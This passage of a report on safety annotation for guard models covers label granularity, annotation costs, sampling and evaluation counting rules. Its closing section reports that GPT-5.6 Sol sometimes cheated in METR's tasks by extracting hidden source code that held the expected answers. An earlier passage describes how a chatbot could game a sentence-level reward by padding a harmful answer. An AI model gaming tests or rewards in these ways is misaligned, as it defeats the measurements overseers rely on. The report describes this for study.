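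Keeping the distribution of votes avoids a premature decision, but it doesn't distinguish a response that everyone finds doubtful from one that divides two confident groups, since both may produce a 60/40 split. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to store each vote with an anonymous annotator ID.

Modelling individuals preserves the most detail, but it requires many labels from each person. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules found only in under-represented groups' models to the majority's model, so that a text is flagged if any group would object. This protects minorities only when they are stricter than the majority. Wang, Díaz and colleagues report one image whose prompt contained a racial slur for Black people. Every Black annotator rated the image safe, and every other annotator rated it unsafe. The added rules could not represent the Black annotators' view,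 because they can only flag more content as unsafe.

Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that existing ways of combining safety labels left contradictions in the data and erased differences between people who belong to several groups at once. A developer who compares women with men, or one ethnic group with another, may not see these differences.

### One standard or preserved disagreement

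One argument for a single standard is that a guard model has to either block a response or let it through. A written policy lets the developer treat similar cases alike, explain a decision to a user and show a regulator which rule applied. Annotators represent nobody in particular. Much of their disagreement is also error, and a developer who preserves all of it will keep labels from people who did not read the text, who made up 19 of the 123 raters in DICES.

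Annotator disagreement is worth preserving because whoever writes the standard may overlook the people it affects. If the dataset keeps only the final label, nobody can later find out that a group consistently objected, or revise the decision without collecting new labels. Disagreement can also show where a policy is unclear before users discover the problem.

Hiring experts does not eliminate disagreement. For its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to users with signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the responses were undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, and it would be lower if the split was less even.

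OpenAI attributes the disagreement to differences in professional opinion, but an agreement rate can't confirm that. One clinician may think a chatbot should contradict a delusion at once, and another that it should first acknowledge the user's fear. Alternatively, they may have interpreted "desirable" differently, or one may have missed a sentence in a long reply. If the clinicians gave their reasons, OpenAI could tell which disagreements call for a better definition and which it has to decide itself.

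The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what a system does and the other is about what a developer records. The developer can train the guard model on verdicts that follow the written policy and still keep the individual votes behind them. Standards can also differ by area. A chatbot could let users choose how much crude humour they see, while refusing to give anyone instructions for building a weapon.

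## Dividing an annotation budget between fine and coarse labels

Extra categories, repeat votes and written reasons take annotators more time. A developer with a fixed budget of annotation hours has to choose between recording more about each response and labelling more responses.

### Where the hours go

Finer labels raise annotation costs. Annotators need longer training because they have more definitions and borderline cases to learn, and they take longer to label each response. They also disagree more often when categories are similar, so the developer may need more votes per response, and senior reviewers have more disagreements to settle. Some of the new categories will be rare, and annotators may have to read thousands of responses to find a few examples.

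Few projects publish a full account of their annotation hours, but *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated robot videos, does. Its annotators marked the start and end of each event to a tenth of a second, described the event and graded its severity.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Training and calibrating seven annotators | 49 |
| Labelling all 914 clips twice | 245 |
| Adjudication | 49 |
| Reference labels by senior annotators for 180 clips | 72 |
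| Audit of 180 clips | 41 |
| Total | 456 |

One pass through the clips took about 122 hours, and a budget for only one pass would have covered little more than a quarter of the work. The 14% of clips longer than 40 seconds took nearly half the labelling time. Long chatbot responses could also take a disproportionate share of the time, so a pilot should time them separately.

Having a second person label every response takes a lot of time, even when there are only two labels to choose from. At 20 seconds each, the developer's 10,000 responses would take another 56 hours, and settling 800 disagreements at a minute each would add 13 more. The developer could instead label most responses once, after checking that two people agree acceptably on a sample, as in SalamahBench.

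### How much longer fine labels take

Timings that compare a short list of harm categories with a long one are hard to find, so the developer has to extrapolate from other tasks. The closest to safety is in *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), where six physicians rated answers to patients' questions for correctness, relevance and whether they mentioned risks. The physicians rated answers as a whole and also rated six randomly chosen sentences individually.

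*Narrowing the Gap* (2022) reports that in 364 hours, annotators could draw rough boxes around the objects in 12,000 images or exact boxes in about 8,000. For the Penn Treebank, annotators corrected a program's diagrams of sentence structure. Marcus and colleagues found signs that the annotators worked much faster when the diagrams left out minor distinctions.

| Task | Coarser labels | Finer labels |
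|---|---|---|
| Rating a medical answer | 239 seconds (whole answer) | 460 seconds (six sentences) |
| Drawing boxes on an image | 109 seconds (rough) | 164 seconds (exact) |
| Correcting sentence diagrams | 700–750 words an hour (simplified) | 400–500 words an hour (full) |

The finer labels took roughly one and a half to two times as long. The physicians gave six times as many ratings in less than twice the time, probably because reading the question and answer took much of the time for both kinds of label. Bologna and colleagues also calculate that rating only three sentences would cost about as much as rating the whole answer, and that the results would correlate above 0.8 with those from rating six sentences. However, they did not run and time a separate three-sentence task, and annotators who rate fewer sentences still have to read the whole answer.

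The extra time did not always produce better labels. Measured by a version of kappa, agreement about correctness was 0.90 for sentences and 0.74 for whole answers, but agreement about relevance was 0.32 for sentences and 0.71 for whole answers. A sentence can be true or false on its own, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer.

None of these comparisons involved a longer list of categories. The best evidence on how longer lists affect annotation time comes from image labelling. *Omni-DETR* (2022) cites an estimate of about one second per category for deciding whether an image contains each kind of object. At that rate, checking 10,000 responses against 14 harm categories would take 39 hours, and checking them against 84 would take 233. Judging whether a response is defamatory surely takes longer than recognizing an object in an image.

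Choosing one label from a menu takes time too. In *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019), annotators spent 29.9 seconds on each image, including 14.8 seconds looking for the right classes in a two-level menu. A long list can therefore slow annotators down even if, as in Brown and colleagues' experiment with verb senses, it does not lower agreement.

More detailed labels may also fail to improve a model trained on them. *Analyzing the Granularity and Cost of Annotation in Clinical Sequence Labeling* (Sun, Xu and Suominen, 2021) found that a model labelled clinical records about as well with a nurse's manual annotations in its training data as without them.

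### Asking in two stages

The developer can save time by asking for a category only when a response is unsafe. In a hypothetical example, annotators need 20 seconds to decide whether a response is safe, and a second group needs 40 seconds to read an unsafe response and choose its category. Answering both questions at once takes 35 seconds per response in this example.

| Method | Calculation | Hours |
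|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 10,000 × 20 s + 1,000 × 40 s | 67 |
| Everything at once | 10,000 × 35 s | 97 |

The two-stage method takes 20 + 40*p* seconds per response, where *p* is the share of responses that go on to the second stage. It is faster than asking everything at once when *p* is below 37.5%. For an enriched pilot sample in which 42% of responses are unsafe, asking everything at once would be slightly faster.

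Labelling in two stages can also reduce training time. If learning the categories takes seven hours, training two specialists instead of ten annotators saves 56 hours, more than the 30 hours saved on labelling. The specialists would need about 11 hours to categorise the 1,000 unsafe responses.

The drawback is that an unsafe response missed at the first stage never gets a category. If annotators miss 10% of unsafe responses, 100 are lost, probably unevenly across categories. Suppose annotators miss 20 of 50 responses with dangerous medical advice but only five of 120 insults. The data would then show 30 cases of dangerous medical advice and 115 insults, so the advice would look about a quarter as common as insults when it is over 40% as common. Annotators who answer everything at once can miss the same responses, but seeing a category called "medical advice" might remind them to look for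 it.

First-stage annotators could send doubtful responses to the second stage along with clearly unsafe ones. Even if this doubled the second stage to 2,000 responses, the total would be 78 hours, still well below 97 hours. The developer could also have someone reread a random sample of 1,000 responses marked safe. If 100 of the 9,100 responses marked safe were actually unsafe, the sample would contain about 11 of them. That is enough for a rough estimate of how many the first stage missed, but too few to show which categories it missed most.

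Disagreements about broad categories are worth settling before anyone chooses a specific label. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three annotators chose a broad category for each tweet and then a specific label. They agreed on the specific label much more often when they had already agreed on the broad category. Some of this is unavoidable, since annotators who choose different broad categories cannot then choose the same specific label. But it also means that money spent on specific labels is partly wasted while the broad category is in dispute.

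### Finding examples of rare categories

Labeling in two stages helps little when a harm occurs in one response per thousand. The developer's 10,000 responses would contain about ten examples. Finding 100 would mean reading 100,000 responses, which would take 556 hours in the first stage alone.

Targeted sampling gives annotators responses that a program has picked out as likely to be useful. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI did this for its moderation classifier:

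1. They drew a large random sample of production traffic, hid personal information and had the latest classifier score every text.
2. They selected some texts at random, some with a high score for a category, and some with a score near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. Annotators labelled the selection, and the researchers retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

| Content | Share of random sample | Share of targeted sample |
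|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful content with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | About 40% |

If targeting made the rare harm 20 times as common, annotators could find 100 examples in 5,000 responses, and the first stage would take 28 hours. Because a targeted sample would make the chatbot's misbehaviour look much more common than it is, the developer should estimate the misbehaviour rate only from randomly chosen responses.

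Audits of annotators' work on rare categories also need targeted samples, because most randomly chosen texts are safe. For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten to which the classifier assigned a probability above 50% of belonging to that category.

Targeted sampling can also save money on common categories. In *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, Engelson and Dagan trained a part-of-speech tagger on passages on which different versions of it disagreed. The tagger needed 18,000 to 25,000 labelled ambiguous words to reach 92.6% accuracy on such words, compared with 98,000 when people labelled every passage in turn.

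The program needs examples to start from. People often find these by searching for keywords, which turns up some forms of a harm more often than others. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested whether later rounds of sampling correct this bias. They looked for hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. Their starting set had 50 examples of this hate speech, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments. A program then chose 100 more comments in each of ten rounds.

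| How the program chose comments | Share of hate speech against other religions found |
|---|---|
| Least certain classification | 2% |
| At random | 17% |
| Least like the comments already labelled | 55% |

The only hate speech in the classifier's training data was against Muslims, and the classifier apparently labeled attacks on other groups as non-hateful with high confidence. Selecting uncertain cases therefore seldom sent those attacks to annotators, and did worse than selecting at random. The overall scores didn't reflect much of the difference in how well the methods found the missing groups. Random sampling had an F1 score of 0.13, and the method that found those groups best had 0.16. Precision was below 0.2 for every method, so most flagged comments were false alarms.

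The bias did not persist in every task. Silcock and Löwe repeated the experiment with news articles, starting with examples about world affairs and searching for sport as well, and every targeted method found 86% to 91% of the sports articles. Sports articles are probably easier to recognise than hate speech. For harms, the developer should mix several methods and keep some random sampling, as OpenAI did. However, Markov and colleagues reported OpenAI's results by category, so those results would not show whether the sampling had missed groups within a category.

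### Detailed ratings or one overall score

Sometimes the fine label is a set of ratings on, say, five criteria, such as accuracy, relevance, safety, clarity and style, and the coarse label is one overall score. A developer who wants a model that predicts all five ratings has to decide whether cheap overall scores are worth buying as well.

Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, answer this for a simplified case. They assume that an overall score is a weighted average of the K underlying ratings, plus random error. The weights add up to 1. The answer depends on a ratio, λ, which multiplies three quantities:

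λ = (cost of detailed ratings / cost of overall score) × (noise in a detailed rating / noise in an overall score) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²)

Noise here means the variance of the random error. The last factor measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 1 if a single criterion determines the overall score and 1/K if all criteria count equally. When the developer knows the weights, overall scores are worth buying only if λ is greater than K.

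An overall score gives information about only one combination of the K ratings, and the other K − 1 independent combinations can be learned only from detailed ratings. If the developer spends a share η of the budget on overall scores, the prediction error is proportional to

(K − 1)/(1 − η) + 1/(1 + (λ − 1)η)

When η is zero, this equals K. Moving a tiny share of the budget to overall scores raises the first term by (K − 1)η and lowers the second by about (λ − 1)η. The move therefore helps only if λ exceeds K.

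With five equally weighted criteria and equal noise, the last factor is 1/5, so buying overall scores helps only if a set of detailed ratings costs more than 25 times as much as an overall score. At 50 times, λ is 10, and the best plan spends 4.8% of the budget on overall scores. This reduces the prediction error by 2% for the same budget, or the cost by 2% for the same error. However cheap overall scores become, the saving stays below 20%, because four of the five combinations still need detailed ratings.

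A cost ratio of 25 seems unrealistically high. Bologna and colleagues' sentence ratings took less than twice as long as their ratings of whole answers, although they were not comparing five criteria with one overall score. But the threshold of 25 assumes that an overall score is as noisy as a rating on one criterion. If it were as precise as the average of five ratings with independent errors, its noise variance would be a fifth as large, and the threshold would fall to five.

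The threshold is higher when the developer doesn't know how annotators weigh the criteria. Some changes in the predicted ratings would have the same effect on overall scores as a change in the weights, so the developer can't use overall scores to distinguish the two. In this case, λ must exceed *d*K/(*d* − K + 1), where *d* is the number of features the model uses to describe each response. The table assumes five criteria that happen to have equal weights, with equal noise.

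| Weights | λ must exceed | Detailed ratings must cost more than | Upper limit on saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 5 | 25 times as much | 20% |
| Unknown, 20 features | 6.25 | 31 times as much | 16% |
| Unknown, 6 features | 15 | 75 times as much | 7% |

The model makes strong assumptions. It treats each rating as a linear function of the features, with independent, normally distributed errors and the same fixed weights for all annotators. It also assumes that the developer knows the costs and noise levels, chooses the type of rating before seeing the response, and has a large budget. Xu and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data that met these assumptions. With known weights and λ at 10, the simulated saving was 2.9% (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 4.4%), consistent with the predicted 2%.

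The result doesn't apply to labelling in two stages. In the model, every response has K ratings to learn, but a safe response has no harm category, so skipping the second question for safe responses loses no information. It also doesn't apply to a developer who needs only the overall score and can collect that directly.

### Correcting a machine's labels

Annotators can also work faster if a program labels the text first and they correct its mistakes. At the start of the Penn Treebank project, Marcus and colleagues compared this with tagging by hand. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four samples of 2,000 words from scratch, then corrected a program's tags on four others.

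| | Tagging by hand | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Errors against a reference version | 5.4% | 4.0% |

For a corpus of 4.5 million words, correcting would take about 1,800 fewer hours than tagging. Some of this difference may be due to practice, since every annotator corrected after tagging and had trained for 15 hours on correcting but only six on tagging. The size of the gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because a later passage in the same paper gives 5.4% as the error rate for corrected text.

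Annotators may also have disagreed less because they partly adopted the program's conventions, as Manning suggests in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*. The same may have happened with GPT-4's suggestions in PKU-SafeRLHF.

When annotators accept an LLM's suggested labels too readily, they can agree more often even as their labels become less accurate. Suppose the LLM suggests the right category for 80% of unsafe responses, and two annotators never change a correct suggestion. If each independently corrects 60% of the mistakes, 8% of each annotator's labels are wrong and the two agree on about 90% of responses. If they become careless and correct only 20% of the mistakes, the error rate doubles to 16%, but agreement rises to about 94%.

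The program can also limit how fine the labels are. To keep up annotators' output, the Penn Treebank project did not require them to add grammatical distinctions that the parsing program had not made. Annotators could delete brackets much faster than they could create them, so the project deliberately left some surplus brackets for them to remove. With harm labels, that approach could leave many unjustified categories in the data if annotators don't delete them.

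The developer can measure the LLM's influence on annotators by hiding the suggestions for 100 of the 1,000 unsafe responses, chosen at random. If annotators choose the LLM's category much more often when they can see it, a specialist can review the responses where the suggestion seems to have changed the label. The developer can also show some deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many the annotators correct, as long as someone removes the planted labels afterwards.

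## Training models on fine and coarse labels

A developer who has paid for harm category labels may need the guard model only to classify outputs as safe or unsafe. The developer can discard the categories before training, or train the model to predict them and then convert its predictions to safe or unsafe. Researchers have compared these two approaches mainly on images, and neither is always better.

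### How fine labels change what a model learns

*Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (Chen, Ding et al., 2019) illustrates the possible benefit of training on fine labels with an example about cats and dogs. If every cat in the training images has visible whiskers and no dog does, a network can separate the two by whiskers alone, and may then misclassify a cat whose whiskers are out of view. A network that has to distinguish breeds must also learn about ears and tails, which help it recognise that cat.

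A guard model trained on two labels, safe and unsafe, could similarly learn to detect unsafe responses by their swear words. If it had to label insults and fraud separately, it would need other features, such as requests for bank details, and these would help it catch politely worded fraud.

The drawback of fine labels is that each category has fewer examples, so the guard model may confuse some of the categories. Confusing two unsafe categories doesn't harm the verdict, because the developer bases it on the total probability of all the unsafe categories. But learning to separate them can still take up capacity that the model needs to separate safe from unsafe.

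The loss, the quantity that training reduces, shows both effects. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose the correct label is harassment, and the model gives harassment a probability of 0.5, hate 0.2 and safe 0.3. The loss is

- with two labels: −ln(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.357
- with three labels: −ln 0.5 = 0.693

*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss on fine labels always equals the loss on coarse labels plus a penalty for confusing fine labels within the broad class. Here the penalty is 0.336. It can help the model learn useful features or make it focus less on the boundary between the broad classes.

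The penalty is zero for a safe response because the developer has only one safe label, so harm categories would add to the training signal for only 1,000 of the 10,000 responses.

### Experiments with images

Chen and colleagues trained some image classifiers on fine labels and others on coarse labels, then tested both groups on the coarse classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of small images.

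| Task | Coarse classes | Fine classes | Accuracy after coarse training | Accuracy after fine training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle (CIFAR-10) | 2 | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| Fruit or vegetable | 2 | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |
| Animal groups (CIFAR-100) | 10 | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| All groups (CIFAR-100) | 20 | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |

In both two-class tasks in the table, fine labels on 40% of the images gave higher accuracy than coarse labels on all of them. On CIFAR-100, the gain from fine labels shrank as the number of coarse classes grew, from 2.69 percentage points with five classes to 2.02 with ten, 0.16 with 15 and 0.01 with 20. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network with many coarse classes has to learn many features even without fine labels. By that reasoning, a guard model with only two labels would benefit most from finer categories.

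These differences are small, and other design choices can outweigh them. When Chen and colleagues added one layer to the network trained on 20 coarse classes, its accuracy rose to 86.33%, higher than with fine labels. They also note that the number of classes at which the benefit disappears depends on the dataset.

Pirovano and colleagues found clearer limits to the benefit of fine labels. They took eight classes from each of four image datasets and grouped each set of eight into two broad classes of four. Training on fine labels gave higher accuracy on the broad classes when there were few training images, but training on coarse labels gave higher accuracy when there were more. With the number of images fixed, larger networks did better with fine labels and smaller ones did better with coarse labels.

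With few images and a large network, networks trained on fine and coarse labels both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the one trained on fine labels made fewer mistakes on new images. With many images and a small network, training on fine labels lowered accuracy even on the training data, apparently because the network could not learn all the fine distinctions without making more mistakes on the broad ones.

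The benefit of fine labels also depended on the choice of broad classes. A network can separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks by detecting paws or wheels, without distinguishing cats from dogs, but it must make that distinction to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. Pirovano and colleagues call a task's boundary redundancy high if the fine labels require many distinctions that the coarse task does not. In their comparison of groupings, fine labels never helped when redundancy was high and consistently helped when it was low. Chen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Fine labels added 0.78 points when the broad classes were animals and vehicles, but up to 2.78 points when each class was an arbitrary mixture of the two.

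Pirovano and colleagues could not measure boundary redundancy exactly on real images, so they also made an artificial dataset of points on concentric circles. The circles alternated between class A and class B. When each circle had its own fine label, training on fine labels never did worse than training on coarse labels, and it did better when points were scarce. The advantage shrank as the fine labels increasingly mixed points from different circles.

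### From images to chatbot responses

Safe and unsafe responses may resemble the mixed groups of animals and vehicles more than the natural ones. Dangerous medical advice looks more like sound medical advice than like an insult, and a bomb recipe looks more like a chemistry lesson than like fraud. So a guard model has to learn a different boundary for each kind of harm, and category labels could help it learn them. This is only an analogy, and it is weaker when the safe responses have no categories of their own.

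The experiments give little direct evidence about text. Pirovano and colleagues found the same switch from fine to coarse labels in forest cover data, so the effect isn't limited to images. But they did not test transformers, which underlie LLMs and most guard models. The trend with network size also reversed for AlexNet, an image network much larger than the others they tested.

Nobody can safely predict from small image networks whether harm categories would improve a guard model's verdicts. A guard model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) would have 800,000 for each of the developer's 10,000 responses, and it would have learned many features of language before seeing any safety label. Older results on text also vary, since some fine tags improved Elworthy's part-of-speech taggers and others made them worse.

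### When coarse labels reveal fine classes

A developer may have the opposite problem and need a guard model that predicts categories when most of the labels are coarse. Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2023) prove in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* that this is possible if the coarse labels preserve enough information, meaning that any two different mixtures of fine classes produce different mixtures of coarse labels. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the minimum share of the difference that the coarse labels preserve.

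The condition holds in the paper's example of two experts who label pictures of cats and dogs. The dog expert names the breed of every dog but labels every cat "cat", and the cat expert does the reverse. If each picture goes to one of the experts at random, half the pictures get a fine label and α is 1/2.

The condition can hold even if no annotator chooses among all the fine classes. Suppose every unsafe response is fraud, hate or encouragement of self-harm. Annotators answer "Is it fraud?" for a random half of the responses and "Is it hate?" for the other half. If 40% of the first half is fraud and 35% of the second half is hate, about 25% of responses overall must encourage self-harm. A model can apply the same subtraction to responses with similar features, and α is again 1/2.

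The condition fails if every annotator labels all three harms "unsafe". A dataset with 90% fraud and 10% hate then gets the same labels as one with 10% fraud and 90% hate, so no number of these labels would reveal the categories.

Even when the condition holds, learning can take many more examples. For a given precision, the number that Fotakis and colleagues need for their guarantee grows roughly as

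k⁴/α²

where k is the number of fine classes. Halving α quadruples the number, and going from 14 to 84 classes multiplies it by 1,296. This is an upper limit for one algorithm, so a real project may need far fewer.

The names of the categories can supply some of the missing information. Mekala, Gangal and Shang (2021), in *Coarse2Fine*, sorted news articles into topics such as baseball and golf when the articles had only broad labels such as "sports". The method has four steps:

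1. A program finds articles that mention the name of exactly one topic under their broad label.
2. GPT-2, an early language model, learns from these articles to write new ones for each topic.
3. A classifier learns from the generated articles and labels the real ones.
4. The articles it labels most confidently replace the original selection, and the process runs once more.

Mekala and colleagues report better results than earlier methods that also relied on topic names. The approach seems less suited to classifying harms, because an article about baseball usually contains the word "baseball" but a hateful response seldom contains the words "hate speech". It also needs informative names, so the researchers dropped three miscellaneous topics. A safety developer's "other" category would cause the same difficulty.

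### Guard models with categories

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters to predict a safe/unsafe verdict and 14 harm categories together. GPT-4.1 supplied the category labels for the unsafe training examples. The researchers compared two rules for the final decision. One used only the model's verdict, while the other also counted a text as unsafe if the model predicted any harm category. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

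| Test set | Verdict only | Verdict or category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (prompts) | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench (prompts) | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| Average of five prompt sets | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| Average of four response sets | 82.7 | 82.7 |

Using the categories as well can only add warnings. This helped on test sets with many clearly harmful prompts and hurt on OpenAI's set, which has more ambiguous ones. On average, there was a small gain for prompts and none for responses.

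Both columns describe the same model, which learned from the category labels. The experiment therefore shows the effect of using category predictions in the decision, but not the effect of category labels on training. To measure the effect on training, Zaratiana and colleagues would have needed a second model trained without those labels.

### Guard models with graded labels

The experiment on SafeAtlas-VL comes closer to comparing fine and coarse labels directly. Wang and colleagues trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on either two labels or five levels, then tested them on the same 11 safe/unsafe tasks. Switching from two labels to five levels improved results more than any other training change they tried. Adding a component that treats the levels as ordered, and so penalizes confusing neighbouring levels less than confusing distant ones, brought a small further gain.

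Wang and colleagues' finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 81.2 on the 11 tasks, compared with 76.8 for the best existing guard model they tested on all 11. The finer labels explain only part of that lead, since they also had a large new dataset.

The result is also weak evidence about severity. For requests and responses, the five levels record how three existing guard models voted, so a model trained on them learns which examples are doubtful. Reducing the votes to two labels discards this information. A developer might get the same benefit by keeping two labels and storing the share of annotators who chose "unsafe".

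Training a model to predict harm types as well as severity can make its severity predictions worse. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) compares two ways to predict severity in harmful chat conversations with a 102-million-parameter language model. A simple classifier that used the model's existing features was right 91.7% of the time, but accuracy was only 81.8% when the model learned harm types and severity together. *Calling the Bluff* attributes the loss to a conflict between the features that separate harm types and those that indicate severity. It proposes a separate network for severity, or a small added component that adapts the shared features, but tests neither.

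Graded labels have a more certain use before training, when the developer decides how strict the guard model should be. Annotators labelled 29,048 examples for AEGIS 2.0, and the majority chose "needs caution" for 3,840 of them. To train a permissive guard model, Ghosh and colleagues counted these as safe. Counting them as unsafe would have raised the unsafe share of the labelled data from 52% to 65% without any new annotation.

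### The verdict and the category need separate scores

A guard model can be good at detecting harm but poor at identifying which kind it is. *HarmThoughts* (2026) tests whether detectors can identify harmful behaviour in reasoning traces, the text that some models produce before they answer. It has 16 labels, which the researchers merged into six groups, then three, and finally into harmful or not. Scores rose as they merged labels. Every method did well with two labels. Training on labelled examples helped with all 16, but even the best methods still had trouble.

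The model that best identifies categories of harm may also not be the best at telling safe from unsafe content. On the Polish data in *PL-Guard*, HerBERT, a small Polish language model, had the best category scores overall but scored slightly below Llama Guard on the safe/unsafe label. HerBERT is the better choice for routing different harms to different reviewers, but a developer might prefer Llama Guard for blocking unsafe content.

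Larger models can still have trouble naming harms. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports an average F1 over seven categories of 0.56 for Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, and 0.50 for the smaller MiniLM-L6. The stronger models scored between 0.63 and 0.78 on physical harm and sexual content, but no model scored above 0.43 on the three weakest categories. The paper attributes these low scores to the definitions of those categories. The small models may also have learned mistakes from a larger model that supplied training labels for them.

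### Rewards for parts of an answer

A reward model usually learns from judgements of whole answers. If one sentence in a ten-sentence answer recommends a dangerous dose, a low score for the answer discourages all ten sentences. Training needs many scored answers to isolate the sentence at fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead scored spans of an answer by type of error, so that training could target the faulty passage.

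OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published a year later, score each criterion separately, but each score still covers the whole response. Developers can then reweight the criteria without collecting new rankings. For example, if InstructGPT's contractors had rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, Ouyang and colleagues could have tried different priorities on the same data.

Someone still has to decide how to combine the sentence scores. Suppose each harmless sentence scores 0.1 and each harmful one scores −1. An answer with one harmful and five harmless sentences gets −0.5, but adding ten more harmless sentences raises the total to +0.5. A chatbot could therefore increase its reward by padding a dangerous answer. Averaging the scores would not prevent this, since the average also rises, from −0.08 to +0.03. Using the worst sentence's score as the safety reward would remove the incentive.

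The quality of span scores also depends on how well people can judge single spans. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians agreed much more on whether single sentences were correct than on whether they were relevant, so a developer could reasonably collect correctness labels for each sentence and a relevance label for the whole answer.

### Random and consistent errors

Whatever labels the developer chooses, some will be wrong. Suppose annotators give the wrong verdict at random with probability r. If a share p of a certain kind of response is really unsafe, the share labelled unsafe is

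r + (1 − 2r)p

When p is 1/2, this is also 1/2, whatever the error rate. As long as r is below 1/2, random errors therefore don't move the boundary between "probably safe" and "probably unsafe", but they make the difference between the two sides harder to detect. With r at 20%, the difference shrinks to 60% of its true size, and a model needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many examples to detect it equally well.

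A model can become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. Wang and colleagues had five people assign levels to 600 items and took the most common choice for each. The original labels matched that choice for 52.5% of the items, while predictions from the model trained on such labels matched it for 59.8%. The model probably averaged out some of the errors in individual labels.

Random errors can still do harm, because a large network can memorise wrong labels. Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned some of CIFAR-10's fine labels, always within the correct broad class. With 3% reassigned, the benefit of fine training fell from 0.78 points to 0.13. With 10% reassigned, fine training did 0.30 points worse than coarse training. If annotators choose the wrong harm category for 30% of unsafe responses, the developer may get better safe/unsafe verdicts by training without the categories.

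Consistent errors can do more harm than random ones. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 responses tell people with diabetes to replace insulin with herbs, and the guidelines don't mention herbal cures. If annotators mark 40 of the 50 as safe, a guard model will learn to allow such advice. Forty errors spread at random across the dataset would hardly affect the model. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same annotators would make it more confident that the advice is safe, and a test set with the same mistake would count its answers as correct. Reward models also learn consistent errors. If annotators keep preferring replies with a US suicide hotline, a chatbot trained with the reward model learns to give that number to users everywhere.

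Training can correct for some labelling errors. In *Learning from Indirect Observations*, Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2019) have a model predict the true class, then use known error rates to calculate which label an annotator would probably have given. Training compares this label with the recorded one. The method can account for annotators labelling a quarter of hateful responses as harassment, for instance. It works only if different probabilities of the true classes lead to different probabilities of the recorded labels, and it may need more data than training on correct labels would.

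Zhang and colleagues also assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. The insulin example violates this assumption, because annotators may recognise most dangerous medical advice and miss only advice about herbal remedies. The developer has to find such a gap by reading responses, then correct the guidelines and relabel the affected texts. If annotators also recorded the topic of safe responses, the developer could reread just the medical ones.

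## Reporting evaluation results and revising the scheme

The misbehaviour rate that the developer reports depends on the rules for counting labels as well as on the chatbot's responses.

### Rules for counting disputed cases

Suppose annotators mark 88% of responses safe, 7% controversial and 5% unsafe. The unsafe rate is 5% if controversial responses count as safe and 12% if they count as unsafe. Leaving them out gives 5/93, or 5.4%.

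The rule can also change which of two chatbots looks safer. If 2% of a second chatbot's responses are controversial and 8% are unsafe, it does worse than the first when controversial responses count as safe (8% against 5%) but better when they count as unsafe (10% against 12%).

A published average can combine both rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* takes the better of strict and loose mode on each test set, which gives the largest Qwen3Guard model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts. But an operator has to choose one mode before seeing the scores. The same model averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, the best competing guard model.

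### How METR's estimate depends on cheating

A counting rule changed a result much more in June 2026, when METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

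| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR warns that none of these numbers is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

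The confidence intervals do not account for the choice of rule. The interval for the standard rule has an upper bound of 40 hours, which is below both other estimates. In a January note, METR (2026) put its usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, but changing the rule multiplies this estimate by more than 20.

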